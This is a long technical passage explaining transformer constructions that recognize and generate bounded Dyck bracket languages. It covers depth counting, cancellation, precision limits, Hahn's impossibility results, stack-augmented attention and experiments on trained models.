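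The position term also depends on the final length n, which a generator that writes one symbol at a time may not know, so n has to be an upper bound chosen in advance. *The Transformer Cookbook* lists −1/j as another way to favor later positions without using n. But −1/j and −1/(j − 2) differ by roughly 2/j², which is much smaller than 2/n when j is close to n, so the scores need a multiplier that grows with the square of the length.

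The lookup is possible with softmax, but it needs much larger scores than the published formula gives. This matters for comparisons with trained models, because Yao and colleagues offer the head as an explanation for the nearly hard attention that other researchers had observed in such models.

### From the stack top to the permitted symbols

The second attention block passes on the vector of the current position and the vector of the stack top, side by side. The feed-forward network must then determine whether another bracket may open and which symbol may close the stack top.

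Another bracket may open if the depth is below D. The network can compute this from the first entry of the depth vector, cos θ(d_i), which falls as the depth increases. With D = 3, this entry is 0.83 at depth 2 and 0.55 at depth 3. A test with a threshold between these values outputs 1 if a bracket may open and 0 if not.

For the closing symbol, the network compares the type code of the stack top with the code of each possible closing bracket. Suppose the codes have m bits. If the retrieved code is z_1, …, z_m and a candidate's code is b_1, …, b_m, the number of bits that agree is

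Σ_r [ b_r z_r + (1 − b_r)(1 − z_r) ]

Each candidate's code is fixed, so this sum is linear in the retrieved bits and their complements, and the final linear map can compute it for all candidates at once. The correct closing bracket agrees in all m bits and scores m, while any other disagrees in at least one bit and scores at most m − 1. Each opening bracket scores m if a bracket may open, and 0 otherwise.

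The start token also has a type code, and the end of the string acts as its closing partner. The output map that Yao and colleagues write out lists only the 2k brackets, but one more row for the end token completes it. With two bracket types we could use the codes 00 for the start token, 01 for round brackets and 10 for square brackets. The scores at three positions of the running example are then:

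| Position | Depth | Retrieved code | `(` | `[` | `)` | `]` | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In every row, the symbols that a stack would permit score 2, and all others score 1 or less.

The final softmax turns a one-point difference in scores into a small difference in probabilities. At position 6, each of the three permitted symbols receives about 28.5%, but ending the string still receives 10.5% and the wrong closing bracket 3.9%. If we multiply the final map by 10, each permitted symbol receives about 33.3% and ending the string about 0.0015%. A threshold such as ε = 0.1 then separates permitted from forbidden symbols at every position, as the definition of generation requires. With k types, a permitted symbol's probability can be as low as about 1/(k + 1), so a larger k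 requires a lower threshold. Unlike the multiplier in the attention head, the factor of 10 need not grow with the length of the string.

Yao and colleagues' network also stops opening brackets when it needs all the remaining positions to close the ones already open, a restriction that is not part of the definition of Dyck-(k,D). For example, if the maximum length were 8, the prefix at position 6 would have two brackets open and two positions left, so both positions would have to hold closing brackets.

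### Checking a closing bracket

The generator finds the open bracket that the next symbol may close. When a recognizer checks a closing bracket at position i, that bracket has already lowered the depth, so the recognizer has to look for the stack top as it was just before position i.

The partner of a closing bracket at position i is therefore the latest opening bracket j whose depth equals d_(i−1). The head keeps the same key and value, and only replaces u_i in the query with the depth vector for d_(i−1).

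The network does not need to attend to the previous position to obtain this vector. The previous depth is d_i − 1 if the current symbol is an opening bracket and d_i + 1 if it is a closing bracket. The first layer computes the depth vectors for both possibilities and uses the openness bit to choose between them. If a is an entry of the vector for d_i − 1, and b is the corresponding entry of the vector for d_i + 1, the network computes

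max(a − (1 − o_i), 0) + max(b − o_i, 0)

The entries lie between 0 and 1. The sum is a for an opening bracket, because o_i is 1, and b for a closing bracket, because o_i is 0.

In the running example, the depth just before the closing bracket at position 6 is d_5 = 3, so its partner is the latest opening bracket at depth 3, the round bracket at position 5. The depth just before the closing bracket at position 7 is d_6 = 2, so its partner is the square bracket at position 4. Both closing brackets have the same type as their partners.

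In the invalid string `( [ ) ]`, the round closing bracket at position 3 has d_2 = 2, so the head retrieves the square bracket at position 2. The types differ, so the network marks an error.

The type comparison is exact and takes only a few operations. If the two codes have bits x_r and y_r, the network can compute

max(1 − Σ_r |x_r − y_r|, 0)

The result is 1 if all the bits agree and 0 if any differ. A feed-forward network can compute each absolute difference as max(x_r − y_r, 0) + max(y_r − x_r, 0).

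These checks produce an error bit at each position. A third layer gives higher keys to positions with an error, so hard attention from the last position finds an error if there is one. The depth checks described earlier handle strings whose depth goes out of range or that end with brackets still open.

Yang and colleagues write the check slightly differently, in a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. They add 1 to the depth of every closing bracket, so that both halves of a pair have the same number. In the running example, the numbers are:

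| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` |
| Number | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In a valid string, the brackets with a given number alternate between opening and closing, so a closing bracket's partner is the nearest earlier bracket with the same number. The lookup therefore no longer needs an openness term, but it needs a stricter causal mask that stops a position from attending to itself.

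Their program handles Dyck-k without a depth bound. Their general theorem guarantees that a softmax network can run it if the scores are multiplied by a factor of order n³ log n. This is much larger than the 3n above, but the program may work with a smaller factor.

### The cost of the network

The generator has two layers and uses memory of order log k per token in each layer. With 20 bracket types, the vector at each position holds 9 numbers, five of them for the type code, plus a few for intermediate results. The output of the second attention block holds two such vectors, so it is about twice as wide.

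This measure counts the numbers stored for a single token, and the network keeps a vector for every position in the string. The depth bound D affects the size of the scores through the factor 20D², but it does not affect the width.

The measure also leaves out the precision of each number, which Yao and colleagues put at order log n bits. In the running example with D = 3, the competing scores are around 182 and may differ by only 2/n. The common 16-bit floating-point format spaces numbers between 128 and 256 an eighth apart, so once n is greater than 16, two of the scores can round to the same number and the head can no longer pick out the newer bracket.

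*The Transformer Cookbook* cites a 2024 proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues that a one-layer transformer cannot recognize Dyck languages if its size grows more slowly than the length of the string.

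## Can brackets be matched without counting depth?

A network can also match brackets without computing their depth, by cancelling them from the inside out. It first pairs opening brackets with matching closing brackets right next to them. It then ignores those pairs, so brackets further out become neighbors and can pair up in the next layer.

Yao and colleagues use this idea to recognize Dyck-(k,D) with D + 1 layers. The first D layers are identical, and each cancels one level of nesting. The last layer checks whether any unmatched brackets remain. Every head uses hard attention, so none can compute the averages that depth counting relies on.

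### What each position stores

The vector at position i has five parts. Three are the same as in the depth-counting network and never change: the type code t_i, the openness bit o_i and the position i/n. The end token has an openness bit of 0, like a closing bracket. The other two parts start at 0, and each layer updates them:

- the match bit m_i, which becomes 1 when the bracket finds its partner;
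- the error bit e_i, which becomes 1 when the bracket meets a partner of the wrong type.

### Finding the nearest unmatched bracket

Each of the first D layers has three heads. One carries the existing information forward, as before. The left head sees only earlier positions, and the right head sees only later ones. They score position j as follows:

- left head: j/n − m_j
- right head: 1 − j/n − m_j

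An unmatched position scores at least 0, and a matched bracket scores less than 0. The left head selects the latest unmatched position and the right head selects the earliest, so each head returns the nearest one on its side.

We can complete the running example to the valid string `( [ ] [ ( ) ] )`, with the end token at position 9, so n = 9. The first layer matches positions 2 and 3, and positions 5 and 6. In the second layer, the left head at position 7 gives scores of 0 to the start token, 0.11 to position 1 and 0.44 to position 4. The four matched brackets score between −0.78 and −0.33. The head therefore selects position 4, the correct partner.

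### Updating the match and error bits

The feed-forward network compares each opening bracket with the bracket the right head found, at position r, and each closing bracket with the one the left head found, at position l. If one is opening and the other closing, they match if they are the same type and cause an error otherwise. If both are opening or both are closing, nothing changes.

Write s_r and s_l for bits that are 1 when the types agree. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the update rules are:

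new m_i = m_i ∨ (o_i ∧ ¬o_r ∧ s_r) ∨ (¬o_i ∧ o_l ∧ s_l)

new e_i = e_i ∨ (o_i ∧ ¬o_r ∧ ¬s_r) ∨ (¬o_i ∧ o_l ∧ ¬s_l)

The feed-forward network computes "and" of two bits as max(x + y − 1, 0), and "not" as 1 − x.

The error rule must set the error bit only if m_i is still 0, because otherwise it also applies to brackets that already have partners. In the example, the first layer matches the round bracket at position 5. In the second layer, the nearest unmatched position to its right is the square bracket at position 7, so without this condition the rule would report an error in a valid string. The traces below include this correction.

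### A valid string and a type error

In these tables, U means unmatched, M means matched and E means error. The first shows the valid string:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` |
| After layer 1 | U | M | M | U | M | M | U | U |
| After layer 2 | U | M | M | M | M | M | M | U |
| After layer 3 | M | M | M | M | M | M | M | M |

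The first layer leaves `( [ ] )` unmatched, the second leaves `( )`, and the third leaves nothing.

The opening brackets at positions 2 and 4 have the same depth, but they pair with their closing brackets in different layers. The layer depends on how many levels of brackets a pair contains, not on how many surround it. An empty pair cancels in the first layer, and any other pair cancels one layer after the last pair inside it cancels. A valid string with a maximum depth of D therefore cancels completely within D layers, however long it is.

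Swapping the last two symbols gives `( [ ] [ ( ) ) ]`. The depths are the same as before, but two pairs now cross:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `]` |
| After layer 1 | U | M | M | U | M | M | U | U |
| After layer 2 | U | M | M | E | M | M | E | U |
| After layer 3 | U | M | M | E | M | M | E | U |

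The second layer compares the square bracket at position 4 with the round bracket at position 7. They cannot match, so they stay in place and prevent the brackets at positions 1 and 8 from being matched.

### The final check

The last layer gives each position the key e_i + 1 − m_i and the value (e_i, m_i). The key is 0 for a matched bracket, 1 for an unmatched bracket and 2 for one with an error. Hard attention from the end token therefore selects an unmatched bracket or one with an error if either exists. If every bracket is matched, the head returns (0, 1) and the network accepts. For the crossed string, the head returns (1, 0) from position 4 or 7, and the network rejects.

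A closing bracket with nothing to close eventually meets the start token, and an opening bracket that is never closed eventually meets the end token, unless another unmatched bracket lies between them. The match bits of the start and end tokens also begin at 0. In a valid string of depth D they are still 0 after D layers, so the final check must skip them or it would reject the string. Yao and colleagues do not mention this exception.

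The check is correct because cancellation is reversible. If every bracket has cancelled, we can rebuild the string by putting the pairs back in reverse order, and inserting a matching pair into a valid string keeps it valid. An invalid string therefore leaves at least one bracket unmatched, so the match bits alone are enough to reject it, and the error bits only show where the types disagreed. The same check enforces the depth bound, since a string with D + 1 levels still has an unmatched pair after D layers.

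### One bracket type and two levels

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, give a simpler version for one bracket type and a maximum depth of 2. *The Transformer Cookbook* turns a similar construction into explicit vectors. Each position starts with

(o_i, 1, 0, 0, i/n)

Here o_i is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The second number is an active bit, the opposite of a match bit: it stays at 1 until the bracket finds its partner. The two zeros are temporary storage for the symbols on either side. The network then works in three steps:

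1. Two heads copy the symbols immediately to the left and right into the temporary slots. The feed-forward network sets the active bit to 0 if the current symbol forms a pair with one of them, and clears the slots.
2. Two more heads fetch the nearest symbols that are still active, and the feed-forward network applies the same test.
3. The network accepts if every active bit is 0.

For `( ( ) ) ( ( ) ( ) )`, the first step cancels the three inner pairs and leaves `( ) ( )`. The second step cancels the rest.

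Yang, Chiang and Angluin also trace the invalid string `( ) ) ( ( ( ) ) ) (`, which has five opening and five closing brackets. After two rounds, positions 3, 4, 9 and 10 remain. Position 3 is an extra closing bracket, positions 4 and 9 form a pair with two more levels inside it, and position 10 is an opening bracket that is never closed. Their version needs no position encoding because its heads break ties in favor of the nearest position.

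The *Cookbook* handles k bracket types and depth D by encoding each bracket as a number from −k to +k and repeating the matching step D times. The number's sign shows whether the bracket opens or closes.

The *Cookbook*'s formula for the scores in step 2 has a sign error. It gives position i a score of i/n − (a_i − 1), where a_i is the active bit. This is i/n for an active bracket but i/n + 1 for a cancelled one, so hard attention would select the cancelled bracket. In `( ( ) )`, the last bracket would attend to position 3 instead of position 1, and the network would reject a valid string. Changing the first minus sign to a plus fixes the left head. The right head also needs a position term that favors earlier positions.

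### What the 2026 verification proves

Wang, Wang and Kang (2026), in *An Algebra of Transformers*, apply process algebra to the *Cookbook*'s depth-2 network. Process algebra is a formal verification method that uses equations to reason about the order of a system's actions.

They write the network as a sequence of actions: reading the string, embedding it, two rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, and producing the output. They then replace all the internal actions with silent steps, which the axioms of the algebra allow them to delete. In the remaining equation, which has only visible actions, the network reads a string, outputs its final active bits and returns to waiting for input.

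The derivation does not depend on what the hidden actions compute, so it would also work for a network with a faulty matching rule. Wang and colleagues even repeat the score formula with the wrong sign, although they separately define the nearest active brackets correctly. They state that a string is valid exactly when all the active bits are 0, but they do not derive this in the algebra, and they leave the all-zero test to the external environment. The argument about reversing the cancellations, not this derivation, shows that the matching method is correct.

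### From brackets to other grammars

Researchers have also used layer-by-layer grouping for grammars with richer rules than bracket matching. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies grammars in which every sentence has a tree of the same fixed depth d and no symbol can contain another copy of itself. The network starts from the words, and each layer replaces completed groups with the symbol for the larger phrase they form.

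They prove that d transformer layers, followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers (layers without attention), can predict which words may come next with an error as small as desired. A grammar of depth 3 therefore needs 3 transformer layers and 22 feed-forward layers in this construction. In an earlier construction by Zhao and colleagues, the number of layers grew with the length of the sentence, and that length can be exponential in the depth of the grammar.

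Attention in this network depends only on position, so each layer needs a separate head for every possible tree shape. There are 4,181 ways to nest ten bracket pairs at most three deep. If each had its own tree shape, every layer would need at least 4,181 heads. The cancellation network needs only three, because its heads use match bits to determine where to attend. It also handles strings of any length, whereas these grammars generate only finitely many sentences.

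The theorem shows that a number of layers proportional to the depth is enough, but it doesn't show that this many are necessary. Matching brackets doesn't require that many, since the depth-counting generator has two layers for every D.

### How the two designs compare

| | Depth counting | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Layers for generation | 2 | D |
| Layers for recognition | 3 | D + 1 |
| Memory per token in each layer | O(log k) | O(log k) |
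| Total memory per token | O(log k) | O(D log k) |
| Attention | uniform, then hard | hard throughout |
| Direction of attention | left only | left and right |
| Layer normalization | required | not required |

Cancellation suits recognition, where the whole string is available from the start. It is less suited to generation because the right head must attend to later tokens, which a causal mask blocks. An opening bracket's match bit can then never show that its closing bracket has arrived, so a standard language model cannot run this network.

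Yao and colleagues adapt the construction to generation by adding a special token at the end of the prefix and keeping attention bidirectional. Once everything after the stack top has cancelled, the stack top is the nearest unmatched bracket to the left of this token. The cancelling takes at most D − 1 layers, so the token can retrieve the stack top's bracket type in layer D. But each new symbol can change the match bits of earlier brackets, so the network has to process the whole prefix again for every prediction, whereas a causal network can reuse its earlier vectors.

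Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that transformers using hard attention to earlier positions alone can recognize every star-free language. The star-free languages are a class of regular languages that includes all bounded Dyck languages. The proof relies on reading the answer at the last position, and it does not establish how many layers a bracket recognizer would need.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) show in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that a causal network can recognize Dyck-(k,D) using only counts over the prefix. Their recognizer needs at most three successive rounds of counting, but its width grows in proportion to kD.

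Such a recognizer can keep separate counts for each bracket type at each level of nesting. After a closing bracket, every type must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets at that level. In `( [ ) ]`, the round bracket at position 3 closes level 2, which has one round closing bracket but no round opening brackets, so the network rejects the string. This method still counts depth, but it doesn't have to find a bracket's partner.

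### What each design would leave in a trained model

The two main designs should produce different attention patterns. In a depth-counting network, the first layer spreads its attention over the whole prefix and the second attends to the top of the stack. In a cancellation network, the first layer attends to adjacent symbols, and later layers attend to more distant ones as the brackets in between cancel.

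Depth counting and cancellation also store different information. In the running example, depth counting gives the opening brackets at positions 2 and 4 the same depth vector, but cancellation distinguishes them after one layer because only the bracket at position 2 has been matched. The opening brackets at positions 2 and 5 have different depths, but cancellation matches both in the first layer.

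Experiments by Yao and colleagues are evidence against cancellation in small causal models. Their transformers with two or more layers, trained on Dyck-(8,10), predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on strings no longer than those in training. A two-layer network using cancellation could find the top of the stack only when the brackets after it were nested at most one level deep. The trained models also used a causal mask, which rules out the right head because it blocks attention to later brackets. Friedman and colleagues found broad first-layer attention in their two-layer models, which also fits depth counting better than cancellation.

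Deeper models trained on richer grammars may still build structure from the bottom up. Nandakumar and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained 12-layer transformers on artificial grammars. Linear probes could recover the symbols for larger phrases from the final layers, and some heads attended to the boundaries between phrases. Both findings are consistent with bottom-up grouping, but recovering a phrase's symbol from the final layers does not show that the model computed it one level at a time.

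## Why bound the depth, and what fails without a bound?

The cancellation network needs an extra layer for every extra level of nesting, and the depth-counting network has to separate depth vectors that lie closer together as the maximum depth D grows. These difficulties are specific to the two designs, but bounding the depth also makes the language itself regular, so a fixed amount of memory is enough to recognize it.

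### Counting the possible stacks

Each level of a stack can hold any of the k bracket types, so there are k^d possible stacks of height d. For k ≥ 2, the number of stacks with height at most D is

1 + k + k² + … + k^D = (k^(D+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

With one bracket type and a maximum depth of D, there are D + 1 possible stacks of open brackets. A finite-state machine can recognize the language with one state for each stack and one more for strings that have already failed. It needs all of these states because the sequence of closing brackets that correctly empties one stack fails on every other.

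| Bracket types k | Depth bound D | Possible stacks | Bits to store one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | about 1.2 billion | 31 |
| 20 | 10 | about 11 trillion | 44 |

Without a bound, m opening brackets in a row, each one of k types, can leave k^m different stacks. Since m has no limit, no fixed number of states is enough. This does not settle what a transformer can do, because a transformer keeps a vector for every position, so its memory grows with the string.

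### Bounded brackets are star-free

Yang and colleagues prove that hard-attention transformers with strict masks and no position encodings recognize exactly the star-free languages. A strict mask stops a position from attending to itself. A language is star-free if we can build it from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition.

Equivalently, a language is star-free if its smallest finite-state machine never cycles through two or more states when it reads the same string repeatedly. The set of bit strings with an even number of 1s fails this test because each 1 switches the machine between "even" and "odd".

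Dyck-(k,D) passes. Suppose the machine reads some string u repeatedly. There are three cases:

- If u raises the depth overall, repeating it eventually exceeds D and the machine rejects.
- If u lowers the depth overall, repeating it eventually produces a closing bracket with nothing to close, and the machine rejects.
- If u leaves the depth unchanged, it removes some brackets from the top of the stack and puts the same number back. A second reading either removes and replaces those new brackets, which gives the same stack again, or finds a wrong type and rejects.

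For example, reading `) [` changes the stack from `(` to `[`. Reading `) [` again fails because `)` does not match `[`. Repeating the string therefore never returns the machine to `(`, so there is no cycle.

Without position encodings, hard attention needs the strict mask to recognize bracket languages. If positions can also attend to themselves, it can recognize only languages in which repeating a symbol next to itself never affects validity. Repeating the opening bracket in the valid string `( )` gives `( ( )`, which is invalid.

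Softmax attention has a similar difficulty without a start token. On a run of opening brackets, every position computes the same average, so the network cannot distinguish depth 1 from depth 2. According to Yang and colleagues, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal found that transformers of this kind could not learn Dyck-1 with a depth bound of 2. A start token solves the problem by making the average depend on the number of brackets.

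### Why hard attention fails on unbounded depth

Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) that no hard-attention transformer can recognize Dyck-k at all lengths, even with one bracket type. The proof assumes that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as strings get longer, and that each head reads one position. It allows any position encoding, any weights and unlimited precision.

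The central theorem concerns strings in which we fix some symbols and leave the others free. For any such network and any fraction C below 1, we can leave at least Cn of the n symbols free and still make the output depend on at most c of them. The number c does not grow with n. The proof works through the network one layer at a time:

1. For each head at each position, rank the input positions by the highest attention score that each could reach with any choice of symbol.
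2. Fix a few highly ranked symbols so that they reach their highest scores. The head will then never read a position ranked below them.
3. Different heads may need different values for the same symbol. A probabilistic argument shows that some choice works for every head while leaving enough symbols free.
4. Each vector in the first layer now depends on a limited number of symbols. Treat these vectors as the new input and repeat the argument for the next layer.

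To apply this to brackets, suppose that c is small and that a string of 1,000 symbols is long enough for the theorem to apply to a given network. Fix the first 200 symbols as opening brackets and the last 200 as closing brackets. By the theorem, we can fix at most 100 of the middle 600 symbols so that the network's output depends on only c of the rest. Even if all 100 are closing brackets, they only lower the depth from 200 to 100. We can therefore still choose the free symbols to make the string valid, or make it invalid without changing the c symbols that matter. The network gives both strings the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

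The 200 opening brackets at the start make this possible, and they require a depth that grows with the length of the string. In a bounded language, a few fixed symbols can decide the answer on their own, because D + 1 opening brackets in a row make any string invalid. Hahn's method then produces no contradiction, which is consistent with the cancellation network from the previous section.

### The disproved lower bound on precision

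Yao and colleagues also stated a theorem that a hard-attention network whose numbers have fewer than order log n bits cannot recognize Dyck-(k,2), where depth is bounded at 2. The theorem is false, although the intuition behind it is reasonable. A p-bit code has only 2^p values, so when p is below log₂ n, some of the n positions must share a code. For 1,000 positions, distinct codes require 10 bits.

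The proof adapts Hahn's method. It fixes a small share of the string as short matched groups, nested at most two deep. This is meant to make the vector at each position depend only on the symbol there. If this worked, the network could not detect errors among the symbols left free.

Yang and colleagues' result contradicts the theorem, because their networks recognize bounded Dyck languages with a number of bits that does not depend on n. They report that Binghui Peng, one of the theorem's authors, told them that a lemma in the proof is false.

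A simple example of what goes wrong is a head that gives all positions the same score, uses a strict mask to hide the current and later positions, and breaks ties in favor of the latest remaining position. At position i, this head reads the symbol at i − 1 without any position encoding. For no vector to depend on the symbol before it, we would have to fix every symbol except the last, not just a small share of them.

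The mask and the tie-breaking rule can therefore replace a position code. If we remove i/n from the cancellation network and let ties favor the nearest position, each vector needs only the type code and three more bits. For 20 bracket types, that is 8 bits at any length. The requirement of order log n bits comes from the encoding i/n, not from the task. The depth-counting generator, however, does need more precision as length grows, because it works with averages such as d_i/i.

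### Why softmax attention has trouble with single symbols

Hahn's second result concerns softmax attention. It shows that changing one input symbol, other than the last, changes the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by n. The assumptions are stricter than for hard attention:

- The layers, heads and weights stay fixed as n grows.
- The position encodings stay within a fixed range.
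- Every function applied to a single position is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input.

Precision can again be unlimited. These conditions keep every attention score between −A and A for some fixed A, so no position can receive a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). With A = 2, the limit is about 5.5% for 1,000 symbols and 0.055% for 100,000. Changing a symbol can greatly alter the vector at its own position, but it affects other positions only through weights of order 1/n. A fixed number of layers can increase the constant, but the factor of 1/n remains.

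The correct closing bracket can depend entirely on one earlier symbol. In the running example `( [ ] [ ( ) ]`, the only closing bracket allowed next is round. If we change the first symbol to a square bracket, it must be square instead. In a long string with this structure, a network that meets Hahn's conditions gives almost the same prediction whether the first bracket is round or square.

To turn this into a limit on prediction, Hahn uses random Dyck-2 strings from a grammar that adds a bracket pair with probability p and stops with probability 1 − p at each step. Some fixed share P₀ of long prefixes end in a closing bracket and still have an open bracket to match. The next symbol after such a prefix is a closing bracket with probability 1 − p, and the network can then do no better than guess its type. Its cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the correct symbol a low probability,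 therefore stays above the best possible value by at least

P₀ · (1 − p) · ln 2

as n grows.

Hahn's result leaves open the possibility that the network always picks the correct bracket. It could give the correct type a probability of 0.501 and the wrong type 0.499, and choose correctly every time with a cross-entropy close to that of guessing. Hahn explains that ruling out perfect accuracy for softmax attention on similar problems would solve a long-open question in complexity theory. Whether Hahn's result rules out generation depends on how generation is defined. The threshold definition from Hewitt and colleagues sets no minimum gap between the probabilities of permitted and forbidden symbols, so a gap that shrinks with n can satisfy it. Hayakawa and Sato's definition requires accurate probabilities, which Hahn's result rules out under the same assumptions.

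Bounding the depth does not remove this limit. The string `( [ ] [ ] [ ]` never goes deeper than 2, however many `[ ]` pairs are added, yet the next closing bracket always depends on the first symbol. Under Hahn's bound, a network meeting these conditions cannot reliably read even the second-to-last symbol of a long enough string. A softmax construction for bounded brackets must therefore break at least one of these conditions.

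### How the constructions escape the softmax limit

Layer normalization makes the depth-counting network violate the Lipschitz assumption. For example, when D = 3, the network represents depths 1 and 2 at position 1,000 as (0.001, 0.004) and (0.002, 0.003) before normalization. These vectors are about 0.0014 apart. Normalization scales them to length 1, which increases the distance to about 0.34, a factor of about 240. At position 10,000, the factor is about 2,400. Because this sensitivity grows with position, no single constant bounds it.

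This workaround is weaker in practical implementations. *The Transformer Cookbook* notes that standard layer normalization adds a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, which makes the operation Lipschitz continuous again. In the example at depth 1, the four numbers that enter normalization have variance 8.5/i², which falls below a common choice of ε, 0.00001, after about position 920. By position 10,000, the normalized vector has about 9% of its intended length. Scaling up the numbers first can delay the problem, but no fixed scale works for every length.

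The second layer avoids this limitation differently. Its softmax version needs a multiplier that grows with n, so the network's weights do not stay fixed.

Hahn points out that these limits apply to arbitrarily long strings. For any maximum length N, some transformer can process every string up to that length perfectly if its layers, heads or weights can grow with N.

### How the margins shrink

Yao and colleagues extend their generator to unlimited depth by replacing D with n in the angle formula. This works in theory, but it puts the depth vectors extremely close together. The table compares this with a fixed bound of D = 3. The second column shows how much one extra level of depth changes the average at the last position, before normalization.

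| Length n | Change in the average | Smallest gap between depth vectors, D = 3 | Smallest gap with n in place of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.000049 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.0000005 |

The gap is how far the dot product for the two closest depths falls below 1. Normalization restores the same gap at every length n when depth has a fixed bound, but without a bound the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n².

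The position term in the second layer then has to shrink too, or a recent bracket at the wrong depth could score higher than an older one at the right depth. Yao and colleagues reduce it from j/n to j/n³, so the scores of two opening brackets at the same depth may differ by only 2/n³.

With D = 3 and 16-bit numbers, the head can fail to pick out the newer bracket once the string is longer than 16 symbols. With 32-bit numbers, that limit rises to about 131,000. In the unbounded version, the best scores are around 22, where 32-bit numbers are about 0.000002 apart. The margin of 2/n³ falls below this spacing after about 100 symbols.

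### Adding a stack to the transformer

Another way to handle unlimited depth is to build a stack into the architecture. An ordinary stack either pushes or pops, and these all-or-nothing choices do not work with gradient-based training. Researchers therefore use differentiable stacks, which blend the results of several actions.

In *Stack Attention*, DuSell and Chiang replace one attention block with a differentiable stack. In the simpler of their two versions, the network assigns probabilities to pushing, popping and doing nothing at each position, then averages the stacks these actions would produce, weighted by those probabilities. For example, after `( [`, the top of the stack is `[`. If the network then reads `]` and gives popping a probability of 0.9 and doing nothing 0.1, the new top is 90% `(` and 10% `[`.

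The second version simulates a nondeterministic pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine that has a stack and can follow several sequences of actions at once. It averages the stack top over all these sequences, in total time that grows with the cube of the string's length.

Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, use a distribution over positions to represent the stack top. A push points to the current position. To pop, the network finds the position j that is now on top and returns to whatever was on top just before j. At position 7 of the running example, the closing bracket removes the bracket at position 4. The top just before position 4 was position 1, so the pointer moves there. If α_i(j) is the weight on position j after step i, and position 0 represents the empty stack, a pop from a nonempty stack computes

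α_i = Σ_{j≥1} α_{i−1}(j) · α_{j−1}

This needs neither a depth count nor a depth bound, but each step depends on earlier ones, so the network loses much of the parallel processing that makes ordinary attention fast.

DuSell and Chiang tested their stacks on Dyck-2 by training five-layer transformers on 10,000 strings of 40 to 80 symbols and evaluating them on strings of up to 100. The simpler stack predicted the strings better than standard attention, and it learned to push after opening brackets and pop after closing ones. The nondeterministic stack did well at the training lengths but poorly on longer strings, even though it can represent the simpler stack's method. So a more powerful stack does not guarantee that training will find the rule that works at every length.

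The closest Li and colleagues came to testing bracket languages was a task in which models carried out a series of pushes and pops and output the final stack. When the models predicted all the output symbols at once, adding a stack raised accuracy from 50.4% to 93.1% on inputs longer than those in training. On evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 5, adding a stack raised accuracy only from 30.1% to 34.3%.

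DuSell and Chiang argue that a transformer with their nondeterministic stack attention can recognize every context-free language. Li and colleagues contrast this claim with their own results, concluding that their stack-attention model handles "some, but not all" deterministic context-free languages, a smaller class. They suspect that the difficulty is counting modulo a number, which star-free languages do not require.

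These positions are compatible. DuSell and Chiang's claim is about what suitable weights could compute, while Li and colleagues measured what their models learned. The mechanisms also differ: the nondeterministic stack includes a finite-state machine that can keep a count modulo a small number, and Li and colleagues' stack has no such machine. The dispute hardly matters for Dyck-k, because pushing opening brackets and popping at closing ones is enough.

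The benefit for ordinary language is less clear. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, DuSell and Chiang's nondeterministic stack reduced perplexity from 92.84 to 88.54, but their simpler stack increased it to 98.67. When Li and colleagues added a stack to the pretrained model GPT-2 and fine-tuned it on the same collection, perplexity rose from 21.26 to 32.36. DuSell and Chiang also had mixed results in translation, and one explanation they consider is that natural language may contain few deeply nested structures.

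## Do trained transformers attend to the last unmatched bracket?

Small transformers trained on bracket strings often attend to the last unmatched bracket, and a head can place nearly all of its attention on it. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) first described this pattern. Researchers have since found heads that attend to opening brackets in models of ordinary text, program code and chemical formulas. The pattern is often weaker in these models, and few of these studies test nested brackets.

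### Training with and without a start token

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, four heads per layer and about 1.6 million parameters. The task was generation, although the paper's title uses the word "recognize". After each symbol, the network had to output the set of brackets that could come next. A string counted as correct only if every set was right.

The training data for each language consisted of 32,000 random strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The grammar set no depth bound, but a string of 50 symbols cannot nest more than 25 levels deep. The test strings were all longer than the training strings. One version of the network read a start token before each string and the other did not. The table shows the percentage of test strings that each version got right:

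| Language | Lengths 76–100, no start token | Lengths 76–100, start token | Lengths 102–126, no start token | Lengths 102–126, start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100 | 100 | 98.88 | 100 |
| Dyck-2 | 14.52 | 93.34 | near 0 | 58.82 |
| Dyck-3 | 32.62 | 93.18 | 5.50 | 66.88 |
| Dyck-4 | 42.94 | 93.78 | 9.08 | 72.38 |

The scoring is strict, because a single mistake makes the whole string count as wrong. If mistakes were independent, getting 58.82% of strings right at a length of about 114 would require about 99.5% accuracy at each position.

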